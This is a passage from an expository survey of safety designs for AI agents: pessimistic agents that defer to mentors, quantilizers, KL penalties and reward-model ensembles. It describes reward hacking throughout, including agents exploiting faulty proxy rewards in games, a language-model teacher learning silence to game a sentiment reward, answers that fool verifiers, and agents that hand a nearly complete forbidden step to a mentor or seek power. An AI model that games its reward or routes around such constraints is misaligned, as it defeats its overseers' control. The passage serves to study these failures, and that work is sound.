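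The example also shows a gap in the protection. "The observer becomes 99% sure" is an unprecedented event that a simple program can check for, so if β is high enough, the agent will probably not cause it. But Cohen and Hutter show that this event is certain to happen. Both can be true only if the mentor usually makes the choice that finally convinces the observer.

This can happen because the agent evaluates each plan as though it will carry out every step itself, ignoring what the mentor might do. It can bring an event within one step of happening and then hand over to a mentor who completes it by acting normally. Suppose the delivery robot stops at a gate and asks for help. A dispatcher who would never knowingly send it across a playground might tell it to drive on because they can't see the playground behind the gate.

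Cohen's post describes a partial remedy. "Taking an action that will probably lead to E later" is also an event, so the theorem can cover it. But predicting E is harder than recognizing it, so this event needs a higher β and may be too complex for the agent's list of models to include.

### Harmless firsts and harmful precedents

The theorem applies to anything that has never happened before, whether or not it is harmful. A robot that avoids its first playground for this reason will also avoid its first footbridge, even if the footbridge is safe and saves ten minutes.

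Every situation is new in some respect, so the agent could never act if it avoided all novelty. It can act because β excludes models that are too improbable, which tend to be those built around complicated events. Whether the agent avoids a new event therefore depends on how simple the event is to describe, which has little to do with how bad it is. The robot might refuse to pass a blue door because it has never passed one, yet be willing to park where it will delay an ambulance, because recognizing that problem takes a long program.

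Once an event has happened, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will avoid causing it again. If the dispatcher sends the robot across an empty playground, the guarantee no longer covers "crossing a playground". It can still cover "crossing a playground while children are there", which has not happened, but that event is more complicated and needs a higher β.

The mentor's own behavior therefore matters a great deal. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with β high enough, the agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take, provided a simple enough program can identify those actions. This result does not rule out the agent picking up the mentor's bad habits. But the mentor only has to avoid taking dangerous steps itself, and does not need to be good at spotting them in the agent's behavior. In some other designs, a person watches the agent and blocks harmful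 actions, and may not realize where a series of harmless-looking steps is heading.

### The true model and the cost of computation

The proof assumes that the true model is on the agent's list. Cohen and Hutter can make this a mild assumption by including every world that a computer could simulate, but the calculation is then too large to carry out. A designer who shortens the list may leave out the true model, or μ_E for the event that matters. The guarantee then no longer holds, much as Carey's robot could not be corrected when its beliefs ruled out the programmer's mistake.

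Cohen and Hutter provide an algorithm that approximates the agent's choices, but it considers every possible history up to a planning horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an allowed error of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even with only two actions, two reward levels and nothing else to observe, the algorithm would consider about 10^276 histories.

Cohen suggests that a practical version might use an adversary. The agent would propose a plan, and the adversary would search for a simple world model that fits past observations but in which the plan turns out badly. A limited adversary would sometimes miss such a model. Because of the optimizer's curse, the agent would tend to choose plans whose dangers the adversary had missed. Cohen warns that approximations of the agent might lose its safety guarantees.

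### Putting the pessimism into the beliefs

A newer design in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) produces similar caution in an agent that maximizes expected value. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is also possible, where L is large. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it expects little gain from trying something new and sees a risk of losing much more.

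Suppose L is 1,000, the agent currently earns 0.9 per step, and a new scheme would raise this to 1. The agent will reject the scheme if it sees more than about a one in 10,000 chance that the scheme leads to −1,000 per step forever. If even its best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, the agent hands control to a mentor. In this example, that happens when the best plan has at least about a 0.2% chance of that outcome.

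The designer does not have to set a penalty for each forbidden outcome, because the agent's prior includes models where reward falls to −L as soon as some simple new condition is met. These models serve the same purpose as μ_E. An agent can therefore maximize expected value and still avoid forbidden outcomes that nobody has listed, if its designers make its beliefs pessimistic enough about new conditions.

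Ebtekar and Cohen report a safety bound that is tighter than the 2020 paper's and does not depend on how complex the environment is. They also show that, over the first T steps, the agent's prospects are close to those of its best mentor, or better, at all but a number of steps that grows roughly as T^(2/3).

The catching up could still take very long. One term in their bound on the agent's shortfall is

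8L(L+1)² / (1−γ)³ × ln(1/w(μ))

where γ is the discount factor. If L is 1,000, γ is 0.99 and w(μ) is 0.01, this term alone is about 3.7 × 10^16. The shortfall can't exceed the number of steps, so the bound gives no information about at least the first 37 quadrillion of them. The real agent might learn much faster than the bound requires, but a larger L, which makes it more cautious, also weakens this guarantee.

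The agent also relies on its mentors for a long time. To keep learning from them, it hands over control at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, for periods that slowly get longer. With γ at 0.99, the mentors would be in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step, 26% around the billionth and 4% around the trillionth. The design still assumes that the mentors are safe. The agent's prior, like that of the 2020 agent in its most general form, cannot be computed exactly.

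### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent can also do without world models and ask for help when a situation is unlike any it has asked about before. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, 2024) study an agent that tries to avoid irreparable harm over T steps. They multiply its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, because small risks accumulate. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has less than a one in 20,000 chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

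They first show that asking for help is not always enough. In the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor is perfectly safe. To prove this, they divide the possible situations into many small sections and make the safe action in each one independent of the others, so advice about one section is useless elsewhere.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks for help 1,000 times. That leaves at least 9,000 sections where it must guess between two actions, and it will guess wrong in about half of them. If each wrong action carries an average risk of one in 40,000, the agent's chance of getting through all million steps is about one in 77,000.

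Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore assume that the mentor's behavior follows a pattern the agent can learn. The agent knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and this set must be simple enough for ordinary learning methods to work. They also assume "local generalization", meaning that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray will usually apply to a 3.1 mm spot.

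The agent's algorithm combines two rules. Under the first, the agent keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following, lowers the weights of policies that conflict with the mentor's answers, and normally acts on a policy drawn according to the weights. This limits how often it makes mistakes. Under the second, the agent checks before acting whether the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar enough situation, and asks the mentor if not. This limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

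Under these assumptions, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's approaches zero as T grows, and so does the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help. The bound on the extra risk is proportional to T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. This bound rises before it falls, and the decline starts after about 20 steps when n is 1 but only after about 1.3 billion when n is 10.

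This agent needs a reliable way to tell whether two situations are similar, but it does not need a probability for every possible world, and its guarantee does not depend on its beliefs about its reward. A similarity measure based on how flat and open the ground is might treat a playground as similar to a parking lot, and the robot would then cross the playground without asking. In their 2025 paper, which extends the approach to agents that also pursue a reward, Plaut and colleagues note that they assume perfect detection of unfamiliar situations, which is still a major open problem. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because computing its list of candidate policies takes a lot of computation. The agent currently learns only from the mentor's answers, so giving it a set of examples at the start might reduce how often it has to ask.

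The guarantee also depends on how good the mentor is. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to use AI for a task if nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe. Their agent aims only to match its mentor. According to the 2025 paper, Vanessa Kosoy proved in 2019 that an agent can eventually do as well as possible even if its mentor does not, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. Kosoy's result requires a finite number of situations and hypotheses.

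### When there is nobody to ask

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain. Abstaining earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Similar situations have similar rewards, and the agent starts out knowing one situation in which acting is worthwhile.

They prove that some caution is necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts on its first step can have an infinite expected loss. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and stops acting in parts of that region where acting turns out to be harmful. The agent's average shortfall per step goes to zero if its situations keep coming from the same distribution, but learning becomes very slow when situations have many dimensions.

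Their second proof shows where caution stops helping. Suppose the agent meets only situations at a distance T from the familiar one over T steps. Acting might earn 1 point every time, or it might lose points in proportion to T. The agent can't find out which by abstaining. If it never acts, it may miss T points, and if it acts even once, it may lose about as many. No algorithm can make the average shortfall go to zero in both cases. Liaw and Plaut conclude that the agent should then abstain at every step, so a delivery robot would never leave the depot.

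## Quantilizers: a cap on departure from ordinary behavior

A quantilizer limits how far an agent can move from ordinary behavior, without requiring it to judge what might be forbidden. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea as a researcher at MIRI, and MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper*, summarizes the main results. The designer supplies a base distribution, a reference pattern of behavior such as the routes human couriers take and how often they take each one. The agent ranks those routes by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random in proportion to how often the couriers take it.

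If q is 1, the delivery robot behaves like the couriers. If q is 0.01, it chooses from the best 1% of what they do. As q approaches 0, it ends up taking the highest-scoring route any courier would ever take.

### The 1/q bound

Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution. A quantilizer keeps only a fraction q of that distribution and scales it up so that the probabilities add to 1. Each action it keeps becomes at most 1/q times as likely as before, and all others get a probability of 0. So the quantilizer's probability of taking action a satisfies

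Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning any harm that the proxy reward leaves out. This cost is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_γ[c]/q

Suppose couriers cross a playground on one trip in 10,000, and q is 0.01. The robot will then cross it on at most one trip in 100. The robot reaches that limit if the playground route is in the top 1% by proxy reward, because the route then makes up a hundredth of what the robot chooses from. A robot that maximized the proxy reward would cross the playground on every trip if that route scored highest.

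The uncertainty here is the designer's. The robot ranks routes by a single fixed score and can be certain that the score is right. A quantilizer therefore doesn't need the first two of the four premises, that the agent gives unfamiliar outcomes some chance of being forbidden and that it values them less for that reason. It does require the designer to know that ordinary behavior seldom does serious harm.

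A quantilizer also needs little search. Commenters on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post, suggest drawing N outputs from a language model and choosing at random from the best few, or keeping only the best one (best-of-N sampling). An output that the model produces with probability p appears among N draws with probability at most Np, so the agent can't choose it more often than that. Limited search therefore does protect when the agent's options come from ordinary behavior, though it didn't protect the planner that considered a million forbidden routes.

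### Why no other rule guarantees more

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer achieves the highest proxy reward of any rule that keeps the expected hidden cost within 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the hidden cost turns out to be.

To see why, suppose a rule takes some route more than 1/q times as often as the couriers do. If the hidden cost falls entirely on that route, the rule's expected cost is more than 1/q times theirs. The rule must therefore respect the cap on every route. The rule that earns the most within the cap is a quantilizer, which gives the best route as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add to 1.

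This makes quantilizing a form of worst-case planning. If the designer knows only that the couriers' average hidden cost is at most k, the quantilizer's true reward is at least

E_Q[U] − k/q

on average, where U is the proxy reward. Suppose the couriers' proxy rewards follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and k is 0.01. The guarantee is then highest when q is about 0.03, at 1.9 points. With q at 0.001 the robot finds better routes, but the guarantee falls to −6.6 because the hidden cost may be a thousand times the couriers'. If k is really 0.1, a q of 0.03 guarantees only −1.1, and the designer should have chosen about 0.2.

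### When the hidden reward can also be positive

The bound treats everything missing from the proxy reward as harmful. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers a hidden reward that can also be positive and assumes that its average over human demonstrations is at least −k. So a teacher may leave something out of the written reward but must then demonstrate it properly.

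If the hidden reward can never exceed some limit c, quantilizing gives the best guarantee, which is

E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1−q)/q

An unwritten prohibition can only make an outcome worse, so for prohibitions c is 0 and the last term disappears. The term matters when ordinary behavior also does good that the proxy reward leaves out. Suppose 99% of courier trips each bring a hidden benefit of 1 point, because the couriers check on elderly customers, and the other 1% each do 99 points of hidden damage. The average is 0, so the couriers appear harmless. But if the damaging trips are also the fastest 1%, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 picks only those trips and loses 99 points every time. Taylor recognized this problem, and MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

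If the hidden reward can be arbitrarily high but never below −c, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the proxy reward or imitating the demonstrations, and no mixture of the two guarantees more. Suppose the best route scores 12, the couriers average 10, and k is 1. Imitating the couriers guarantees 9 points. Taking the best route guarantees 10 points if hidden losses can't exceed 2, but only 7 if they can reach 5.

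If the hidden reward has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation guarantees anything. Any other agent takes some action more often than the demonstrators and another less often. A huge hidden loss on the first and a matching benefit on the second would cancel out in the demonstrations but leave the agent with a large net loss.

### Tests on three games

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a faulty proxy reward.

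| Task | Human demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reaching the goal quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Distance moved plus time before falling |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball |

In all three environments, an agent trained to maximize the proxy reward exploited it. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish line. The hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, leaned forward and fell over. The pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever.

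To make each quantilizer, Carey trained a neural network to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy rewards. He plotted results for q at 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each. The quantilizers earned a higher true reward than the maximizing agents in all three environments. But only the quantilizer with q at 0.01 in Hopper clearly beat a network that imitated all the demonstrations. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than that network.

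The theory predicted success in a different task, Video Pinball, which was the only one with a guarantee, because its hidden reward was purely a penalty. Carey points out that his quantilizers had only a sample of human behavior to learn from and imitated it imperfectly. In pinball, the top 1% of the 380 games was about four games, compared with 38 attempts in Hopper. The pinball quantilizers' game scores showed no clear trend as q fell, so the networks had probably not learned to reproduce the better games.

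In Hopper, people who leaned further forward also tended to do better, so selecting for lean also selected for good performance. This shows that a poor proxy can still be useful for choosing among human attempts. It only weakly tests the cap on rare harms, because a good test would need demonstrations that occasionally go badly wrong.

### Many choices in a row

The bound weakens when an agent makes many choices. If the robot has a 1% chance of crossing a playground on each trip, its chance of crossing at least one playground in 100 independent trips is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The couriers' chance over 100 trips is about 1%.

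A cap on each choice may not prevent harm that depends on a combination of choices. Suppose a narrow lane can bear occasional traffic but collapses if someone drives on it 100 days in a row. Couriers use it one day in 100, so their chance of causing a collapse in any given 100 days is 10^−200. If the lane is the fastest route, a robot with q at 0.01 uses it every day and is certain to make it collapse, although each day's choice stays within the cap.

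The designer can prevent this by applying q to whole plans of 100 trips. The bound then covers every kind of harm, including the collapse of the lane, but the robot gains much less. If the value of each trip varies independently, choosing from the top 1% of whole plans gains only 0.27 standard deviations per trip, compared with about 2.7 when choosing from the top 1% of routes for each trip.

If the total hidden cost is the sum of costs in separate situations, the designer has an intermediate option, which is to cap how much more often the agent gets into each situation than the couriers do. The designer can compute the best policy under that cap efficiently. But the assumption that costs add up rules out cases like the lane, where the harm comes from the combination.

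### Limiting the average instead

Developers of language models usually keep a trained model near its starting behavior with a KL penalty. The KL divergence of a policy π from the base distribution γ is

KL(π‖γ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/γ(a))

This is an average, over the actions the policy takes, of the logarithm of how much more likely each has become. For a quantilizer it is at most log(1/q), which is 4.6 when q is 0.01. (The unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.)

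The reverse is not true, because a policy can make a rare action vastly more likely without raising the average much. Raising a one-in-a-million action to 10% requires a divergence of only

0.1 × log(0.1/0.000001) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.999999) ≈ 1.06 nats

The action is now 100,000 times as likely as before. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would take it at most once in 10,000 times, but a policy allowed the full 4.6 nats could take it about 38% of the time.

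*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies this problem in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer. It uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits the rise in probability of any fixed set of hacked answers to the square root of half the KL divergence. A divergence of 0.02 nats allows a rise of up to 10 percentage points, and at 2 nats or more the inequality gives no protection.

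A KL penalty can act as a cap if the reward is bounded and training finds the exact optimum. The optimal policy multiplies each output's probability by an amount proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the output's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no output becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely as before. This limit is about 148 when β is 0.2, similar to a quantilizer with q at 0.007, and about 485 million when β is 0.05.

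At this optimum, the probabilities of outputs with equal rewards have all been multiplied by the same factor. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that hacks therefore make up the same share of accepted answers as they did before training, however strong the penalty is. Suppose a model solves a problem honestly once in 100 attempts and fools the checker once in 10,000. Hacks are then about 1% of its accepted answers both before and after training. If the model solves a harder problem honestly only once in a million attempts, but still fools the checker once in 10,000, hacks are about 99% of its accepted answers. A quantilizer that draws only from accepted answers also leaves the share of hacks unchanged. In practice, one network learns from many problems at once, which can make hacks more or less common than this result implies.

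### Extreme errors in the proxy reward

How well a KL penalty works also depends on how often the proxy reward is wrong by a huge amount. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and compare light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors. Extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one, such as that of financial returns.

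They prove that if the error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to 0. Suppose the base policy scores above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy raises that probability to 10/t and otherwise behaves as before, which raises the average score by at least about 10. If t is 1,000, the chance of scoring above t goes from one in a billion to 1%, and the divergence is about 0.15 nats. If t is a million, the average score still rises by at least about 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats.

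The true reward hardly changes, because the new policy nearly always acts as the old one did. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" to mean that optimization achieves nothing, not that it causes a disaster. Their result assumes that the true reward is light-tailed, so it does not cover rare outputs that do enormous harm.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues find a similar contrast between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors when an agent picks at random among outputs that score above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. With heavy-tailed errors, a quantilizer with a very small q does no better on the true reward than the base distribution. Its 1/q bound still holds, but the designer has accepted more risk without gaining any true reward.

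To see which kind of error is realistic, they tested two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used both models to score 30,000 random strings, and the larger one to score another 16,000 strings written by a Llama chat model. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, though the larger model's results on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best string they found 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats but raise the average score by less than 0.03.

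Yet Gao and colleagues found that true reward eventually fell when they optimized against reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because a reward model's errors depend on the quality of the answer. If the model scores mediocre answers erratically, for example, the highest scores will go to mediocre answers. They conclude that KL penalties alone can't explain how well training on human feedback has worked.

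Capping the reward is one fix for heavy tails, but a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would ignore very large gains or losses. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty limits how much a model can learn, and proposes instead steering training toward behavior where the proxy reward stays accurate. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the theory behind that method assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, so its good results on particular tasks don't guarantee that it works in general.

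### When the base distribution is a learned imitator

A KL penalty usually measures how far a policy departs from a model trained to imitate people, not from the people themselves. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show that this difference can make the penalty ineffective. Suppose people never take some action but their imitator takes it one time in 1,000. A policy identical to the imitator would incur no penalty, even though its KL divergence from the people is infinite.

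An ideal Bayesian imitator keeps every hypothesis that fits what it has seen. One such hypothesis is that people behave normally until some event E first happens, and then do whatever maximizes the agent's reward. No amount of data from before E can rule this out. A similar hypothesis, which data also couldn't rule out, made Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoid unprecedented events, but this one leaves the agent room to misbehave.

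If the program for this hypothesis is 30 bits longer than the one for the ordinary hypothesis, the imitator gives it about one billionth as much weight. An agent that waits for E and then maximizes its reward has a total divergence of at most about 30 bits, or 21 nats, over its whole life, even if no human would ever act that way. The limit depends on how simple the reward and the event are to describe, and on a number related to the agent's target reward. More training data helps only by making the simplest remaining new event more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

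A quantilizer would handle this case better. If the imitator gives the plan a probability of one in a billion, a quantilizer that chooses among whole policies with q at 0.01 follows it with probability at most one in 10 million. An agent allowed the same 4.6 nats of KL divergence could follow it about a quarter of the time. But many events E are possible, and the probabilities of all such plans add up.

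Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the Mixtral base model as both the student and the base policy. The agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Each conversation had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward each time. Most of the divergence from the base model came in the first few replies, because once a conversation consists of silence, the base model predicts more silence. With 10 nats, the agent also moved toward silence but sustained it less reliably. The 20-nat agent's replies were empty more often in longer conversations, even though the same budget had to cover more text.

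A divergence of 10 nats is enough to make behavior that occurs once in 22,000 conversations happen every time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep saying nothing to a student who had just said, "I didn't want to bother you." Another language model, used to compare transcripts, chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. The experiment supports the idea that training amplifies simple behavior that an imitator hasn't ruled out, but it doesn't test the theorem's claim about behavior that is simple because it maximizes reward.

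Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the agent asks for help. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, staying close to this imitator means staying at least as close to the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute the imitator efficiently.

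### Where ordinary behavior comes from

The quantilizer's guarantee is only as good as its base distribution. If couriers cross the playground on one trip in 20, a q of 0.01 allows the robot to cross it every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act in, raises the questions of where a designer would get a trustworthy distribution and how to estimate its expected error.

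Random behavior isn't a safe substitute for ordinary behavior as the base distribution. According to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), quantilizers tend to seek power under most goals when their base distribution makes every outcome equally likely. If most of the available outcomes involve gaining control over resources, a random choice from the top 1% will often involve that too.

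A language model trained on human text is a more natural choice, but that text includes fiction about villains and writing by people with bad intentions. A very accurate imitator also leaves a quantilizer almost nothing to choose between. If the imitator assigns 99.99% probability to one action, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 must take that action at least 99% of the time.

A quantilizer might also build another agent to do its job. MIRI suggests that it would usually avoid handing over to a maximizer, because people seldom do anything so bizarre. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers. Both can be true, because the protection depends on how often the people in the base distribution delegate to maximizers. If they are engineers who routinely write optimization software, delegating to a maximizer is ordinary behavior for them.

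### How much optimization a quantilizer allows

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is just a perfect optimizer with a short output. On this view, picking from the top fraction q is equivalent to choosing the best strategy that fits in about log₂(1/q) bits, which is 6.6 bits when q is 0.01 and 30 bits when q is one in a billion. The critics conclude that if limiting an AI's output to 30 bits wouldn't make it safe, quantilizing wouldn't either.

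If the base distribution consists of random programs, any strategy that fits in n bits has a probability of roughly 2^−n, so a quantilizer with q at about 2^−n will score at least as well as the best such strategy. Conversely, a computer can generate a long list of sample strategies from a fixed formula. At least one of the first few times 2^n strategies on the list will probably be in the top 2^−n, and its position can be written in about n bits. An optimizer with slightly more than n bits can therefore do as well as the quantilizer.

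This argument shows that the optimizer and the quantilizer get similar proxy rewards, but not that they do similar harm. Suppose a hundred strategies are equally common in the top fraction, and the highest-scoring one is forbidden. The optimizer picks it every time, while the quantilizer picks it one time in a hundred. The first part of the argument also fails if the base distribution comes from real people, who may never use a given strategy, however short its description. It applies better to the Bayesian imitator, which gives some probability to every simple behavior. The objection is therefore strongest for a quantilizer that combines a learned imitator with a very small q.

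A larger q avoids much of this problem but makes the quantilizer less useful, because the cap limits successes as well as harms. If one human attempt in a million succeeds at a task, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 succeeds at most one time in 10,000.

### Choosing q

The designer has no general way of knowing which q between imitation and maximization is best. Suppose actions' true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that the proxy reward is accurate except that it overrates a few actions by huge, random amounts, so these always rank highest. The average true value of the quantilizer's choices then depends on how common the overrated actions are.

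| q | 1% of actions overrated | 0.1% of actions overrated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.62 | 1.74 |
| 0.05 | 1.72 | 2.03 |
| 0.02 | 1.33 | 2.32 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 2.43 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

A q of 0.01 is the best in the table if 0.1% of actions are overrated, and worthless if 1% are. The designer can't use the proxy reward to tell which case applies, because it keeps rising as q falls in both. *Embedded Agency* similarly objects that lowering q seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. If each overrated action also did 50 points of harm, the best q in the table would rise from 0.01 to 0.1 with 0.1% of actions overrated, and every q in the table would do net harm with 1% overrated.

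*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilizing to agents whose observed reward may be wrong, but leaves open whether an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns. The same difficulty arises with β in pessimistic agents. Suppose an agent finds an unfamiliar button connected to nuclear weapons. More caution helps if the button starts a launch, but hurts if the button cancels one already under way, because the agent should then press it.

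Sometimes no intermediate setting works. Suppose a safe policy has a proxy reward of 10, a better one has 12, and one that hacks the reward has 20. The better policy is 1 unit away from the safe one, and the hack is 3 units away. If the designer subtracts λ points per unit of distance, the better policy beats the safe one only when λ is below 2 and beats the hack only when λ is above 4.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looked for a suitable λ in four small grid environments, with ten training runs in each. It measured the distance between two policies by how differently they visited the possible situations. When the agents usually took the action they valued most and occasionally a random one, a KL penalty had a workable λ in 40% and 50% of runs in two of the environments and in no runs in the other two. With a different way of choosing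 actions, it had a workable λ in every run in one environment and in no runs in the other three. These penalties applied to an average distance, so the results don't show how a quantilizer would have done, but they do show that there may be no workable middle setting for a designer to find.

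## Uncertainty penalties on learned rewards

Quantilizers and KL penalties restrict every departure from ordinary behavior, including improvements. A designer who could tell where a learned reward is unreliable would need to restrict the agent only there. Researchers have tried this mainly with language models, by estimating how uncertain a reward model's score is and lowering the score accordingly. These penalties work well against errors where the estimated uncertainty is high, but they don't help with errors where it is low, which optimization tends to find.

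### Estimating the uncertainty

A reward model gives each output a single number, so uncertainty has to be estimated separately. The most common method is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same ratings and measure how much their scores differ. The models start from different random settings and process the data in different orders. Training brings their scores together on outputs like those people rated, but the scores can still differ on other outputs.

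Another method keeps one network but makes its last layer Bayesian. That layer multiplies each feature the network has computed by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. Each weight has a probability distribution, which narrows only when the training examples contain that weight's feature. If φ is the vector of features and Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights, the score's variance is φᵀΣφ.

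Suppose one feature marks long answers and another marks answers written as lists. Both weights start with a variance of 1. The network then learns from 99 ratings of long answers, each with a noise variance of 1. This reduces the variance of the length weight to 0.01, but the list weight keeps its variance of 1 because none of the rated answers were lists. The standard deviation of the score is therefore 0.1 for a long answer and about 1 for a long list. The robot in Lavaland stayed unsure about lava for the same reason. But if the network has merged the two features into one that means "looks thorough", a long list has twice as much of a familiar feature, and the standard deviation is only 0.2.

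A designer can also measure unfamiliarity directly, by training a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical outputs. This network should predict less accurately on outputs unlike its training examples, so a large prediction error suggests that the reward model's score is unreliable.

### Three ways to combine the scores

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three rules for combining the scores R₁ to R_k of k reward models into a single score.

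- Mean: (1/k) Σ Rᵢ
- Minimum: the lowest Rᵢ
- Mean minus variance: the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores

One model that greatly overrates an output can raise the mean by itself, so the mean is not a cautious rule. The minimum avoids this problem if at least one model does not overrate the output. In the variance rule, the designer sets the size of the penalty through λ.

In the following example, with invented scores, five reward models rate three answers and λ is 0.5.

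| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 5, 5, 6, 5, 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Off-topic answer that fools one model | 3, 3, 3, 3, 18 | 6 | 3 | −12 |
| Padded list that fools every model | 8, 8, 9, 8, 7 | 8 | 7 | 7.8 |

If only the first two answers are available, the mean rule selects the off-topic one and the cautious rules select the ordinary one. If the padded list is also available, all three rules select it.

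The minimum also depends on where each model's zero is, as it did for the worst-case planners in Lavaland. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between two answers, which determine only the difference between the two answers' scores. Subtracting 10 from all of one model's scores for a prompt doesn't change how it ranks the answers, but it can make that model's scores always the lowest, so that the other four models don't affect the minimum. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small term to the training objective that pushes the two scores in each comparison to sum to zero.

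### What ensembles prevented

Coste and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment as Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on the larger model's preferences, using the same data but different random seeds. In one version, they flipped a quarter of the labels because human raters often disagree.

They first tested best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles achieved up to about 30% more true reward than single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% more when a quarter of them were flipped. The true reward never declined as N grew under the minimum or the variance rule, but it did under the mean when labels were flipped.

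In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules eliminated only part of the decline. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated the rest without noticeably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate the decline, and ended with a much lower true reward.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five reward models disagreed as the language model trained. With flipped labels, their variance grew about 2.5 times when the language model optimized the mean reward, but only about 20% when it optimized the mean minus variance. Optimizing the mean alone therefore moves the language model toward outputs on which the reward models disagree, and penalizing variance largely prevents this.

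### Errors that every member shares

Coste and colleagues built the members of each ensemble from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether this matters. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each one as a reward model five times for each of three tasks, which gave them 25 reward models per size and task.

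The 25 models were almost equally good on ordinary test data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones agreed with human preferences 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time, which testing only on familiar data would have missed.

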